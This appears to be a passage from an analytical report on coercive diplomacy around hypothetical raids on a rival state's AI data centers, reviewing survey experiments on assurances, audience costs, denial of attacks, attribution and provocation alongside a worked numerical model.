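Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that scholars have studied threats at length but neglected these assurances. Power makes a state's threats more credible because it can carry them out at less risk, but it also makes the state's assurances less credible because it can easily come back with another demand. Cebul and colleagues think this helps explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries. They cite Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, who complained about weapons inspections after the first Gulf War that "we do not have any guarantee that you will not attack us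 again". Libya gave up its nuclear program after seeking and receiving American assurances in 2003 that Washington would not press for regime change, but in 2011 the United States intervened against the same government.

They argue that a powerful state can compensate by building a record of leaving compliant targets alone. They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who took the role of policy advisers in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over islands administered by Japan, and threatened to put pressure on American forces in the region if the United States refused. Some respondents read that China had military superiority there, and others that the United States did. All read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam five years earlier, but some read that China had kept to that deal and others that it had gone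 on to press Vietnam for more.

Respondents who read that China had kept its word were about 13% less willing to resist the demand. Their confidence that China would leave American forces alone if the United States conceded was about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale, and they found its threat just as believable as other respondents did. Military superiority made the threat 0.4 points more credible and the assurance 0.2 points less credible, but on balance it made respondents more willing to concede.

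That last result might not hold after an attack. The typical respondent thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could make the threat much more believable. A government that has just wrecked a data center has less credibility to gain, and its victim has more reason to doubt its restraint. Political leaders may also weigh these things differently from the public, although Cebul and colleagues expect the effects to run in the same direction.

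In the worked example, suppose that hitting some other part of the AI program is worth w to the striker's leader even if the rival has complied. The 20% of leaders with a w above 0 would strike anyway. A rival that gives way therefore has a 20% chance of losing 15, an average loss of 3. Even when d is 0, it now gives way only if q is at least 0.52, so the private promise, at 0.45, no longer deters it.

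The leader could restore deterrence with a believable promise of restraint. If he would lose 12 by striking a compliant rival, only leaders with a w above 12 would do it. The rival's risk of being struck after complying then falls to 8%, and the private promise of force is just strong enough again.

### Does a public claim tie the striker to restraint?

An audience could in principle impose that penalty. Cebul and colleagues discuss a 2015 model by Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus in which leaders suffer audience costs for breaking public assurances. They also cite evidence from Levy and colleagues that leaders suffer for entering a conflict after promising to stay out. But Cebul and colleagues doubt that audience costs are a strong signal, and they leave it to others to test how public statements affect assurances.

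After a leader claims an attack, his audience can hold him to restraint only if he has also promised it. A general justification like Israel's in 1981 contains no promise to a rival that stops its program. The audience also has to care whether the leader keeps his promise. Voters who cheered the first raid may forgive another, particularly if they can't tell whether the rival has complied. The promise is more believable when citizens are warier of fighting than their leader is, one of the situations in which Ashworth and Ramsay find that citizens would want to punish a leader for going to war.

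A public assurance causes a problem whether or not it states its condition. If the leader announces that he will spare the program as long as the site stays closed, everyone can see that the rival is obeying him, which raises d. If he leaves out the condition and declares the campaign over, he weakens his own threat. Suppose this declaration makes any further strike cost him 12, while his envoy privately threatens a strike if the rival rebuilds. The chance he will carry out the threat falls from 0.45 to 0.33, and the rival rebuilds.

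A private assurance with the condition attached avoids both problems, if the rival believes it. Yarhi-Milo observes in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* that secret reassurance has led to cooperation, and sometimes peace, between longtime enemies, though many theorists would dismiss it as cheap talk. One plausible reason it works is that the recipient can publish the message, and the leader who sent it may then have to justify himself at home for secretly reassuring an enemy. The drawback is that other countries never learn that he kept his word, so he gains no wider reputation for restraint, which he might need the next time he threatens someone.

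In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) studied attempts to stop nuclear programs in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He found that steps that strengthen a threat generally undermine the assurance that complying will end the punishment. Targets often face several demands at once, so conceding one may not end the punishment. They may also fear what a concession reveals. For example, a government that lets inspectors confirm that a data center is idle could show them where the chips have gone. Pauly recommends that coercers attach separate penalties to separate demands and share what they already know with the target.

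A target threatened by several governments is harder to reassure. Pauly advises the coercer to show that it can restrain the others. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, though, any state that fears a rival's dominance might sabotage that rival's program. A rival that satisfies the government behind the first raid could still lose its next data center to another government's attack, and the first leader's promises to his own voters would not prevent that.

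## Survey experiments on leaders who threaten and back down

In the worked example, the striker's leader is assumed to lose 30 if he publicly promises a second strike and then doesn't launch it. Selection effects make past crises a poor check on that figure, since a leader who expects voters to punish an empty threat usually avoids making one. Political scientists have turned instead to survey experiments, in which they describe an invented crisis to a large group of people, randomly vary a detail, such as whether the president made a threat, and compare the answers.

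Since 2007, researchers have repeatedly tested whether citizens punish a leader for an empty threat. They have paid much less attention to whether the rival expects that punishment.

### What voters think of an empty threat

Most later experiments copy the one that the political scientist Michael Tomz reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked Americans about a foreign country that had invaded its neighbor. Some respondents read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to send troops if the attack continued, then sent none when it did. The United States leaves the invader alone in both stories, so any difference in approval of the president has to come from the threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and military power, and the American interests at stake, to check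 whether the result depended on the kind of crisis.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) report in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that an empty threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points in an earlier experiment. They ran their own version online in the summer of 2014 with 2,226 Americans. Approval was 51% among those who read about a president who stayed out as he had said he would, and 29% among those who read about one who threatened and backed down, a drop of 22 points. The respondents were far younger than American adults overall (86% were under 44, compared with 44%), but results were similar for men and women, and for people with more and less education.

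In some of Tomz's stories, the president displayed force or used it in a limited way before backing down. Tomz found that audience costs rose with the level of escalation. Of the early findings, this is the closest to the data center case, where the government has already used force. It suggests that a leader who has struck once and promised to strike again would suffer more for backing down than one who had only made threats.

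In the worked example, the audience cost covers everything a leader stands to lose, measured against what he gains or loses by striking, so a 22-point drop in approval is not an audience cost of 22. A leader with an election next month may fear that drop more than one who has just won an election. The experiments can show whether voters disapprove and what makes them disapprove more, but not how much risk a leader would take to avoid their disapproval.

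### Disapproval of the retreat and disapproval of the threat

A president who threatens war and then backs down has made a threat and broken his word, while one who stays out has done neither. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) argue in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that earlier experiments did not separate voters' reactions to the threat from their reactions to the broken word. Some voters object to the inconsistency. Others never wanted the country to get involved and would have disapproved of the threat even if the president had carried it out. Kertzer and Brutger call this second reaction a belligerence cost.

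They separated belligerence costs from inconsistency costs by adding a president who threatens and then does use force. Comparing him with the president who stays out gives the belligerence cost, and comparing him with the president who backs down gives the inconsistency cost. The two add up to the penalty in Tomz's original comparison. In their American sample, backing down after a threat lowered approval by 1.36 points, of which 0.56 was a belligerence cost and 0.80 an inconsistency cost. About two-fifths of what looked like punishment for breaking a promise was therefore dislike of threatening or using force.

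*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* reports a repeat of the experiment in seven democracies with about 21,000 respondents. Its supplementary results give the change in approval on a seven-point scale for each comparison.

| | Threatens and backs down, compared with staying out | Threatens and uses force, compared with staying out | Backs down, compared with using force, after a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
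| United States (Kertzer and Brutger) | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |
| United States (repeat) | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |

Voters in all seven countries disapproved of a leader who made a threat and backed down, which is good evidence that the basic finding is not limited to the United States. Germans and Israelis also disliked a leader who threatened and fought, but Indians, Nigerians and, this time, Americans preferred him to one who stayed out. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* raises the possibility that the war in Ukraine made helping an invaded country more popular in the United States.

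The last column matters most for tying hands, because a leader who has made a threat can no longer choose silence and must either follow through or back down. An American leader gains 1.02 points by following through instead of backing down, while an Israeli leader gains only 0.20, because Israelis in the survey disliked both courses. A rival who knew only the standard audience cost, in the first column, would wrongly conclude that a threat commits the Israeli leader (−0.75) slightly more than the American (−0.64).

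Trager and Vavreck had raised a similar objection in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011). Tomz's experiment established that audience costs exist, they argued, but did not compare them with the political costs of going to war. If voters punish a leader more for going to war than for backing down, a democratic leader's threats are much less credible than the audience cost alone suggests.

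Where voters like the use of force, the leader's promise may not be the main reason a threat is credible. Nigerian respondents preferred the leader who threatened and fought to the one who stayed out by 1.44 points. A rival would have good reason to expect an attack from a leader with such voters even if the leader had promised nothing. The promise adds 0.52 (first column), which is among the smallest figures in the table.

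Individual voters differ as much as countries do. The researchers scored each respondent's general attitude to military force from 1, the most dovish, to 5, the most hawkish. Their estimates imply that threatening and fighting, compared with staying out, lowers a leader's approval by about half a point among the most dovish people and raises it by 0.9 among the most hawkish. Backing down, compared with following through, lowers approval by about 0.4 among the most dovish and 1.35 among the most hawkish. This difference almost disappears in the standard comparison because hawks and doves punish an empty threat about equally, hawks because the leader backed down and doves largely because he made the threat.

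A government with hawkish supporters can therefore commit itself more firmly to a second strike than one whose supporters dislike force, even if polls would show the same audience cost for both. Kertzer and Brutger similarly conclude that the logic of audience costs varies considerably with the leader's constituency. To judge how firm the commitment is, the rival has to know who keeps the leader in power and what those people think of air strikes.

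### A promise that reverses the leader's incentives

Kertzer and Brutger's design leaves out the case of a president who uses force after saying he wouldn't. Levy and colleagues included this case, which they call "backing in", because Abraham Lincoln promised in his inaugural address not to invade the South and ordered an offensive in Virginia a few months later. If voters care about consistency as such, they should punish backing in as well as backing down.

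Respondents also penalized a president who used force after saying the United States would stay out. Of those who read this scenario, 41% approved, compared with 53% of those who read that he threatened force and then used it. This 12-point penalty is about half the penalty for an empty threat.

The same four percentages also show how much a public statement changes a leader's incentive to use force. Using force lowers approval by 10 points, from 51% to 41%, for a president who has said he will stay out, and raises it by 24 points, from 29% to 53%, for one who has threatened force. The president's statement therefore changes the political reward for using force by 34 points. This supports the idea of tying hands more strongly than the usual 22-point penalty does, at least among these respondents.

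In these experiments, the president who stays out has announced that he will, so he too has made a public commitment. A government that admits a raid and says nothing about the future has not committed itself to either course. Approval of a leader who says nothing at the start may lie anywhere between the two cases, and we can't tell from the experiments how much of the 34 points comes from the threat and how much from the promise to stay out.

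Levy and colleagues suggest one reason why voters judged the empty threat more harshly than the broken promise to stay out. In making the threat, the president had said exactly what would trigger American action, so he had clearly broken his word. The promise to stay out had no stated conditions, and respondents may have heard it as a promise to stay out for now. If so, a precise promise to strike again should commit a leader more firmly than a vague one.

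### How leaders avoid the penalty

Leaders who back down usually explain why. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested such explanations in 2012, and Levy and colleagues adapted their test. In both studies, the explanation eliminated the penalty for backing down relative to never making a threat. Some respondents in Levy and colleagues' study read that the president backed down after new information suggested that involvement was not in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval was 65%, compared with 29% for a president who backed down without explanation, and was 14 points higher than for one who never made a threat. In Levendusky and Horowitz's study, the latter comparison was 39% to 33%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

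The explanation also changes the leader's incentive to attack. A president who had threatened force and could cite new information did 12 points better by backing down (65%) than by following through (53%), so the threat no longer pushed him toward using force.

In the data center case, such an explanation would be easy to produce. Five months after the raid, the leader could announce that, according to his intelligence agencies, the rival was rebuilding the site to run a hospital network, or that most of the chips had gone elsewhere. Few voters could check this. The rival could anticipate it, though, and the worked example shows how much damage that would do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the leader will have an explanation good enough to cancel the audience cost of 30, and that he learns whether he has one before he decides. The chance of a second strike is 0.5 without the explanation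 and 0.2 with it. On average it is

q = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38.

This is just below the 0.4 needed to deter, so the rival rebuilds. The promise deters only if the chance of a good explanation is no more than one in three.

However, the finding is reassuring for anyone worried about lock-in, since a leader with a decent excuse doesn't have to attack merely because he said he would. If the striker's leader has such an excuse, his position is less dangerous, though his promise is also weaker.

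The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a president can avoid the penalty for backing down. Respondents were told as fact that new information had arrived and that the experts agreed with the president. A real leader would have to persuade people of this while opponents accused him of cowardice and retired generals publicly disagreed. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues separated the new intelligence from the experts' agreement and found that each reduced the penalty by itself, the intelligence slightly more. The follow-up did not include an opposition that disputed these claims.

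An explanation also helped the president who had promised to stay out. When he cited new information, 51% approved of his using force, nearly the same as the 53% who approved of a president who had threatened force from the start. A leader who has publicly promised to leave a rival's program alone could therefore strike it anyway and avoid most of the blame by citing new intelligence. This weakens the case for relying on voters to enforce a promise of restraint.

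Why the explanation works depends on what voters were punishing. In Tomz's survey, 72% of respondents said they disapproved because the president said one thing and did another. The figure falls to 61% without those who thought he was incompetent for misreading the situation. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (Nomikos and Sambanis, 2019) puts much more weight on competence and questions the usual assumption that voters punish empty threats for tarnishing the nation's honor. In *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019), Nomikos argues that citizens care more about whether their leader seems competent than about how he manages the country's reputation, and that earlier research therefore overestimated audience costs. He mentions North Korea, which advanced its nuclear weapons program while the United States was threatening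 it.

Levy and colleagues found instead that worry about whether other countries would believe future American threats and promises explained much of the disapproval. Judgments of competence explained less, and did so unevenly. The findings may differ partly because the teams asked about disapproval in different ways. A respondent who calls the president inconsistent may also think he was foolish to make the threat, and which of these views gets recorded depends on the questionnaire.

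The two explanations imply different things about a second strike. If voters mainly want their leader to keep his word, he has to attack the rebuilt site even after the rival has buried it and surrounded it with air defenses. If they mainly want a competent leader, an attack that fails against those defenses could look worse than a sensible retreat. In that case, the rival could weaken the striker's commitment by making the site harder to hit.

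Party loyalty may also protect leaders, because a supporter can dislike how the president handled one crisis and still intend to vote for him. In a 2021 experiment, Croco and colleagues therefore asked separately about approval of the leader's handling of the situation and approval of the leader in general. Most of the percentages above measure approval of the leader's handling of the situation, which is likely to react more sharply to a single episode. A leader thinking about his political survival will care more about general approval.

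### Publics in China and Russia

Much of the interest in AI sabotage concerns the United States and China, so it matters whether a Chinese leader can also commit himself to act by making a public threat. Chinese citizens can't vote a leader out, but they can still disapprove of one who backs down.

In experiments that Jessica Weiss and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, Chinese respondents disapproved more of their government's inaction in a territorial dispute if it had first explicitly threatened to use force. Vague tough talk raised approval even when no action followed. A Chinese leader would thus have reason to answer a raid with angry but imprecise language, which would please people at home without committing him to anything, even if foreign governments took it for a commitment.

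Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston (2018) studied ways a Chinese government might justify backing down in an island dispute, and found that some reduced the public's disapproval. This resembles the American finding on new information. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* also cites an experiment by Li and Chen in China and one by Smetana (2025) in Russia, and concludes that all four studies suggest audience costs exist in dictatorships.

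Even if the public disapproves of a leader who backs down, that disapproval may not threaten his position in a country without regular competitive elections, and a rival may discount it for that reason. An autocrat may worry more about the party committee or the officer corps than about ordinary citizens, but no party officials or generals were asked in these surveys whether they would punish him.

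### Whether the adversary notices

Models such as Fearon's and Kurizaki's assume the rival understands the penalty for backing down, but for a long time nearly every experiment surveyed citizens of the country making the threat.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed people in the threatened country. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans online, chosen to match the population by age and gender, and described a crisis set in 2035 in which a foreign power, Country A, objects to an American military base in neighboring Country B. For about half of the respondents, Country A's leader made no threat. For the rest, he threatened to remove the base by force if the United States didn't withdraw it. Respondents also read that Country A was either a dictatorship or a democracy. The researchers placed the two countries at random in Europe or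 the Middle East, so that people wouldn't picture a European country on reading "democracy" and a Middle Eastern one on reading "dictatorship".

The experiment had two stages so that respondents would judge how believable the threat was before learning that nobody carried it out. They first judged how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. The researchers then told them that the United States had said it would keep the base and that Country A had done nothing, and asked whether the people of Country A would approve of how their leader had handled the situation.

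The Americans expected a large penalty. The share who thought Country A's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The threat itself also raised the share of respondents who thought an attack likely, by 21.8 percentage points when Country A was a democracy and 23.7 points when it was a dictatorship. The difference was again not statistically significant. Takei and colleagues conclude that leaders of both kinds of country can commit themselves to a threat by raising domestic audience costs.

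The first result is more secure. It removes a doubt about the theory, since the target's public might not have known that foreigners punish their leaders too. These Americans may even have overestimated the penalty, as the actual drop was 16 points in Tomz's survey and 22 in Levy's, although the crises differed. An overestimate is as useful for deterrence as an accurate estimate. If the striker's voters would impose an audience cost of only 10 but the rival believes it is 30, the rival gives way, and the striker's leader has committed himself to very little.

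The experiment shows that threats raise both the expected penalty and the expected chance of attack, but not that the first causes the second. People might find a threat believable for reasons other than audience costs. Takei and colleagues point out that in earlier studies a public threat could have worked by putting the country's international reputation at stake, and the same could be true in theirs. Some respondents may also take a foreign leader at his word, although Fearon's model implies that they shouldn't if a leader loses nothing by bluffing.

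The researchers also counted every kind of disapproval together. That is reasonable for their question of whether the target's public sees the penalty at all. But some respondents may have expected Country A's people to disapprove because their leader had threatened the United States in the first place. Such disapproval would give him no reason to carry out the threat, and might give him a reason not to.

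In an earlier experiment by Makito Takei, private threats made a government seem almost as determined as public ones did. How well the public threats worked depended on other features of the crisis, in a way that Takei takes as a sign of domestic audience costs, so publicity seems to add something. But if private threats work almost as well, most of the 22 to 24 points in the later experiment would probably have appeared even if the threats had been private.

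### Judgments by leaders, and signals other than words

All these respondents were members of the public, but in a real crisis the rival's leader decides whether to rebuild. Takei and colleagues defend surveying the public by arguing that small samples of officials might miss a modest effect, and that public opinion influences what officials do. They also cite research on how people judge resolve, in which ordinary Americans' answers largely matched those of members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

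The same political scientists, Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo, had also asked Israeli legislators about costly signals in a study published in 2018. Public threats and military mobilization both made the legislators think a foreign leader was more resolved. How much a signal impressed them depended more on their general views about foreign policy than on their military or political experience. This is better evidence about decision-makers than any survey of the public, but the legislators were considering an imaginary crisis without time pressure, and the scenario did not include a recent bombing of their country.

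Leaders may also not read signals as intended. Takei and colleagues cite Yarhi-Milo's 2014 finding that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuition than on signals from adversaries. Survey respondents read a one-page story in which the threat is the most prominent event, and Takei's respondents were also asked about approval. The leader of an AI power would receive a threat along with satellite photographs, intelligence reports and years of prior impressions, and might hardly think about the other leader's approval rating unless someone brought it up.

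The evidence on sunk costs is less encouraging. In a 2016 experiment by Quek, more resolved participants were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as the theory predicts, but the expense did not make the threats more credible to the people receiving them. Quek's later work describes four signaling mechanisms. In addition to sinking costs and tying hands, a sender can commit to paying in installments later or pay an initial cost that is partly recoverable. Public claims and raids can combine several of these mechanisms. For example, a government that promises to keep drones near the rival's border takes on an expense that continues for as long as they stay there.

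Quek's result raises doubts about the data center case, where a silent raid deterred rebuilding only because the rival inferred the striker's resolve from it. If the rival overlooks what the striker gave up to carry out the raid, the raid does little to deter rebuilding, which would strengthen the case for adding a public promise. But a raid also demonstrates the means and the will to use force, which paying money in an experiment does not. Quek's result may therefore understate what a rival learns from an attack.

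### A strike already made and claimed

In nearly all of these experiments, a leader makes a threat and then does or doesn't act, and respondents judge the result. In the data center case, the government has already destroyed something and said so, and it may or may not have promised to do it again.

Tomz's scenarios about limited force come closest to a claimed strike, because the president in them has already used force when he backs down. But he backs down while the invader is still advancing, so he has plainly failed. A leader who has shut down a rival's largest data center for five months has achieved something. If he then lets the rival rebuild, voters may feel that he has made his point or be angry that he wasted the raid.

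Timing could also change the answer. Survey respondents read about a threat and a retreat within minutes of each other, then give their opinion. The striker's voters would hear a promise the morning after the raid and learn months later, perhaps from a short news item about construction work, that the leader had not kept it. By then some will have forgotten the promise, and others may have forgotten why the data center mattered.

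A more direct test would describe the same raid on a data center to every respondent and vary only what the government says afterwards. In one version, the government would stay silent while foreign reporters identified it as the attacker. In another it would admit the raid, and in a third it would also promise another raid if the rival rebuilt. The site would then reopen, and the leader would either strike again or do nothing. Citizens of the attacking country would rate their leader, while people in the rival country, preferably including officials, would estimate the chance of a second strike before learning what happened.

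If the admission alone changed neither the rating nor the estimate, the case for claiming the raid would depend entirely on the promise. The silent version would also be a useful check in the rival country, because respondents there who already know who carried out the raid may expect another whether or not the attacking government claims the first. Studying how they react to being attacked requires a different kind of experiment, which asks whether people want their leader to retaliate.

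## Survey experiments on the public of the attacked state

In the worked example, d is the penalty the rival's leader suffers at home for visibly giving in, and a public claim raises d from 0 to 5. Political scientists have studied how a public might react by running survey experiments about attacks on the respondents' own country or its allies. Most measure how strongly people want to hit back, and some test whether it matters if the attacker admits the attack. None of these experiments describes an attack on an AI program, and nearly all the respondents are American or Chinese.

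A demand for retaliation is related to d but distinct from it. A leader might satisfy an angry public with a limited reprisal and then quietly abandon the data center, or rebuild it in defiance and never retaliate. Most of the experiments are therefore better evidence on whether a claimed raid would start a cycle of reprisals than on whether it would stop the rival from rebuilding.

### Denials that contradict the evidence

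Governments often deny attacks that almost anyone can trace to them. For more than a year after soldiers without insignia appeared in eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russia denied that they were Russian. Real secrecy could prevent escalation because the victim can pretend not to know who attacked, but it is less clear why an obvious lie should help.

*Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) tested whether claiming an attack changes how the attacked public responds, using three experiments on representative samples of Americans. Respondents read a fictional news report in which foreign warships attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two of them. Everyone saw evidence of who was responsible. Some then read that the attacking country's foreign minister had claimed the attack, and the rest read that the minister had denied any involvement.

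In the main experiment, independent observers said that the ships looked Iranian. Another version replaced Iran with Qatar, which has better relations with the United States. A later version used Iran again but made the evidence overwhelming. Sailors identified the ships, the US government released satellite images, and foreign intelligence and news investigations indicated that Iran's leaders had ordered the attack.

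Respondents said how strongly they favored condemnation, sanctions, air strikes and an invasion, and Bloch and McManus combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points lower the score was after a denial than after a claim. It also shows their separate estimates of how much of the difference was due to each of three causes.

| | Iran | Qatar | Iran, overwhelming evidence |
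|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 954 | 477 | 492 |
| Fall in support for escalation | 14 | 20 | 3 (could be chance) |
| Part due to doubt about who attacked | 4.4 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| Part due to less worry about reputation | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Part due to feeling less insulted | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 (could be chance) |

Denials worked well when the evidence was moderate, but poorly or not at all when it was overwhelming. In the main experiment, a denial lowered support for air strikes by 22% and support for war by 19%. When the evidence was overwhelming, only the drops in support for condemnation and sanctions were statistically significant.

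Doubt was the most important of the three causes. Some respondents became less sure of Iran's guilt when Iran denied it, even when they were shown satellite images. Bloch and McManus point to distrust of governments and the media, and to the tendency of people who dislike war to reject evidence that might lead to one.

To explain the role of reputation, they compare the attacked country to a professor who forbids outside reading in class. The professor can ignore a student reading on a phone more easily than one holding up a newspaper, because he may not have noticed the phone. A denial by the attacker similarly makes it easier for the attacked government to ignore the attack. It also suggests that the attacker didn't mean the attack as a dare. The argument about insult is similar, since people feel more humiliated when they think the humiliation was deliberate.

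The estimates for each cause are less certain than the estimate of the overall effect. Bloch and McManus assigned the denial at random, but they couldn't assign doubt at random, and a respondent who opposes air strikes may say he doubts Iran's guilt because he opposes them. Even if the three causes don't overlap, they explain less than two-thirds of the fall in the main experiment. When the evidence was overwhelming, doubt alone would have lowered the score by more than it actually fell. Some respondents who saw through the lie may have resented it, which would have offset part of the fall, but the difference could also be chance.

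A denial that works by creating doubt would suit a government that wants to coerce its rival quietly, because the rival's leader will probably know from intelligence agencies who wrecked the data center while the public remains unsure. But the leader also decides how much of the evidence to publish. A denial therefore gives a cautious leader room to avoid a fight by withholding the evidence, but it does little to hold back an aggressive one, who can release the satellite images.

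The experiments compare a claim with an outright denial. Bloch and McManus expect silence, or a refusal to confirm or deny, to calm people less than a denial does, because many will take it as an admission. If they are right, the difference between claiming a raid and saying nothing is smaller than the one in the table. The fictional minister who claimed the attack gave no reason for it and did not threaten another. A real government would probably do one or both, and either could change the reaction.

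### An explosion at a NATO base

An earlier experiment found no such benefit from denial. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) reports a survey of 854 US residents from May 2022, three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents read about a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that was supplying weapons to Ukraine. In the scenario, intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but could not rule out an accident. Some respondents then read that Russia claimed responsibility, and others read that Russia denied it. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for war against Russian forces there.

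Differences in the strength of the evidence can't explain why the studies disagree. The explosion might have been an accident, so Russia's denial could have created more doubt than Iran's.

The attacker's military power is a more likely explanation. Bloch and McManus warn that denials should matter less when the attacker is strong, because many people will oppose escalation whatever the attacker says. Iran and Qatar are much weaker than the United States, while Russia has a large nuclear arsenal. Americans in May 2022 may also have discounted anything the Russian government said, and they may have felt less personally insulted by an explosion in Poland than by the sinking of American ships.

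The two studies also disagree less than they appear to. Pischedda and Cheon asked only about military responses, and Bloch and McManus also found no significant difference on those when the evidence was overwhelming. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none, and a sample of 854 could easily miss an effect of three points.

A raid by one major AI power on another would resemble the Russian case in its military balance. If fear of a nuclear-armed attacker already limits the public's willingness to go to war, claiming the raid may do little to increase demand for military retaliation, but it could still increase demand for sanctions or for rebuilding the site.

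Pischedda and Cheon also asked whether the United States should give in to Russia's demand to stop the flow of weapons. Respondents were less willing to do so when Russia denied the attack, which counts against the argument that silence makes it easier to comply. Pischedda and Cheon suggest that an attacker that hides its role looks unwilling to take bigger risks. It may also look deceitful, which makes people doubt that it would stop if they complied. A simpler possibility is that some respondents believed the explosion was an accident and so saw no reason to make concessions.

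In the worked example, the rival gives way if 25q is at least 10 + d. A claim can raise both sides of this inequality, and in this experiment it seems to have added more to the threat's credibility than to the embarrassment of giving in. That doesn't refute Kurizaki's model of private threats, because every respondent read that President Putin had publicly warned NATO of "unpredictable consequences" if it kept sending weapons. Giving in would have looked like obedience to Putin whether or not Russia admitted the attack. So a government that has already threatened its rival in public may lose some leverage if it then denies the raid, without making retaliation any less likely.

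### How surely and how soon the public knows

When a state claims an attack, the public learns who did it, usually early, and knowing who attacked and knowing it early both seem to matter. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, varied the type of attack, the damage it did, how certain the government was of the attacker's identity, and when this became known. Late discovery and uncertain attribution lowered support for retaliation after both physical attacks and cyberattacks. Support was high at every level of damage, with no detectable difference between levels. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), a survey of 2,025 Americans, also reports that people are less willing to retaliate when attribution is less certain, though this depends on which country is suspected and on the respondent's party.

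In the invented case, the spokesman's claim of responsibility removes both the uncertainty about who attacked and the delay in finding out. Without it, the rival's investigators might need weeks to establish where the drones came from, and by then the public could be paying attention to something else. The claim would probably change less if the rival's government named the attacker within hours and had good evidence.

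However, an angry public may blame a suspect before the evidence is conclusive. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) had respondents read about an unclaimed terrorist attack, either on their own country or on another, that a fictional armed group had probably carried out. Those whose own country was attacked were more likely to name the group with confidence, although everyone had the same evidence about who was responsible. The analysis suggests that anger was one reason. If the same is true of a raid on a data center, silence would protect the attacker from blame better in third countries than in the country it attacked.

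People may be less willing to retaliate against a government that attacks through a proxy, even when they are fairly sure it was behind the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, surveyed 735 US Army cadets at West Point about an attack in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers. When Iran's army had carried it out, 27% of the cadets wanted an armed attack on Iran. When an insurgent group sponsored by Iran had done it, only 7% did, although 71% thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. In that case, however, the cadets could punish the insurgents instead. The rival's public would have no such alternative if the striker's own forces flew the drones.

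### Provocation

Provocation is a threat or attack that makes its target more determined to resist or retaliate. It contradicts the usual logic of coercion, in which harm makes resistance less attractive. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 is a familiar example, but past cases are hard to interpret. Americans may have turned to war because the attack revealed how ambitious Japan was, or because they had long been willing to fight if Japan forced a decision.

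In *Coercion and Provocation* (2019), Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They recruited 1,761 people in February 2016 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into five groups. All five groups read about a dispute between the United States and China over American military operations in the East China Sea, and four also read about an incident. Everyone was then asked how far the United States should go to assert its claims.

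| Incident | Does an American pilot die? | Willing to use force |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 40% |
| China shoots down an American plane | yes | 64% |
| A Chinese plane makes dangerous passes and nearly hits an American one | no | 46% |
| A Chinese plane makes the same passes and hits the American one | yes | 58% |
| An American plane crashes in a storm on a routine exercise | yes | no significant change from no incident |

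After the shootdown, more respondents were also willing to accept some risk of war (58%, up from 42%) and some further military deaths (38%, up from 27%). These effects were roughly six to ten times the effect of describing the US military as superior to China's rather than inferior.

The collision is the most informative part of the design. The Chinese pilot flies equally dangerously in both versions, so a crash should reveal little about China's plans or strength. Respondents judged these to be about the same whether or not the planes collided, but the share willing to use force was 12 percentage points higher after a collision. The collision's effects on tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were smaller and could be due to chance. A pilot also died in the storm version, but respondents became no more determined, so reluctance to waste a life already lost doesn't alone explain the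 result.

When respondents explained their answers, those who had read about the shootdown or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and honoring the pilot, and less to avoiding war. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang argue that coercion makes fighting more damaging for a country but also makes backing down more painful, because it puts the country's honor and reputation at stake.

Their question is closer to d than a question about retaliation would be, because a rival that rebuilds its data center is also persisting with something the attacker objects to. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect a raid to increase public support for rebuilding. It doesn't measure how much a claim adds, because respondents always knew that the plane was Chinese.

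The provocation in this experiment also involved a death, while the raid in the invented case killed nobody. The near miss raised willingness to use force by only 6 points over no incident, a difference that could be due to chance. A raid that kills a few technicians could therefore provoke the rival's public far more than one that destroys only machinery. The hour and target the striker chooses might then matter more than what it says publicly about the raid.

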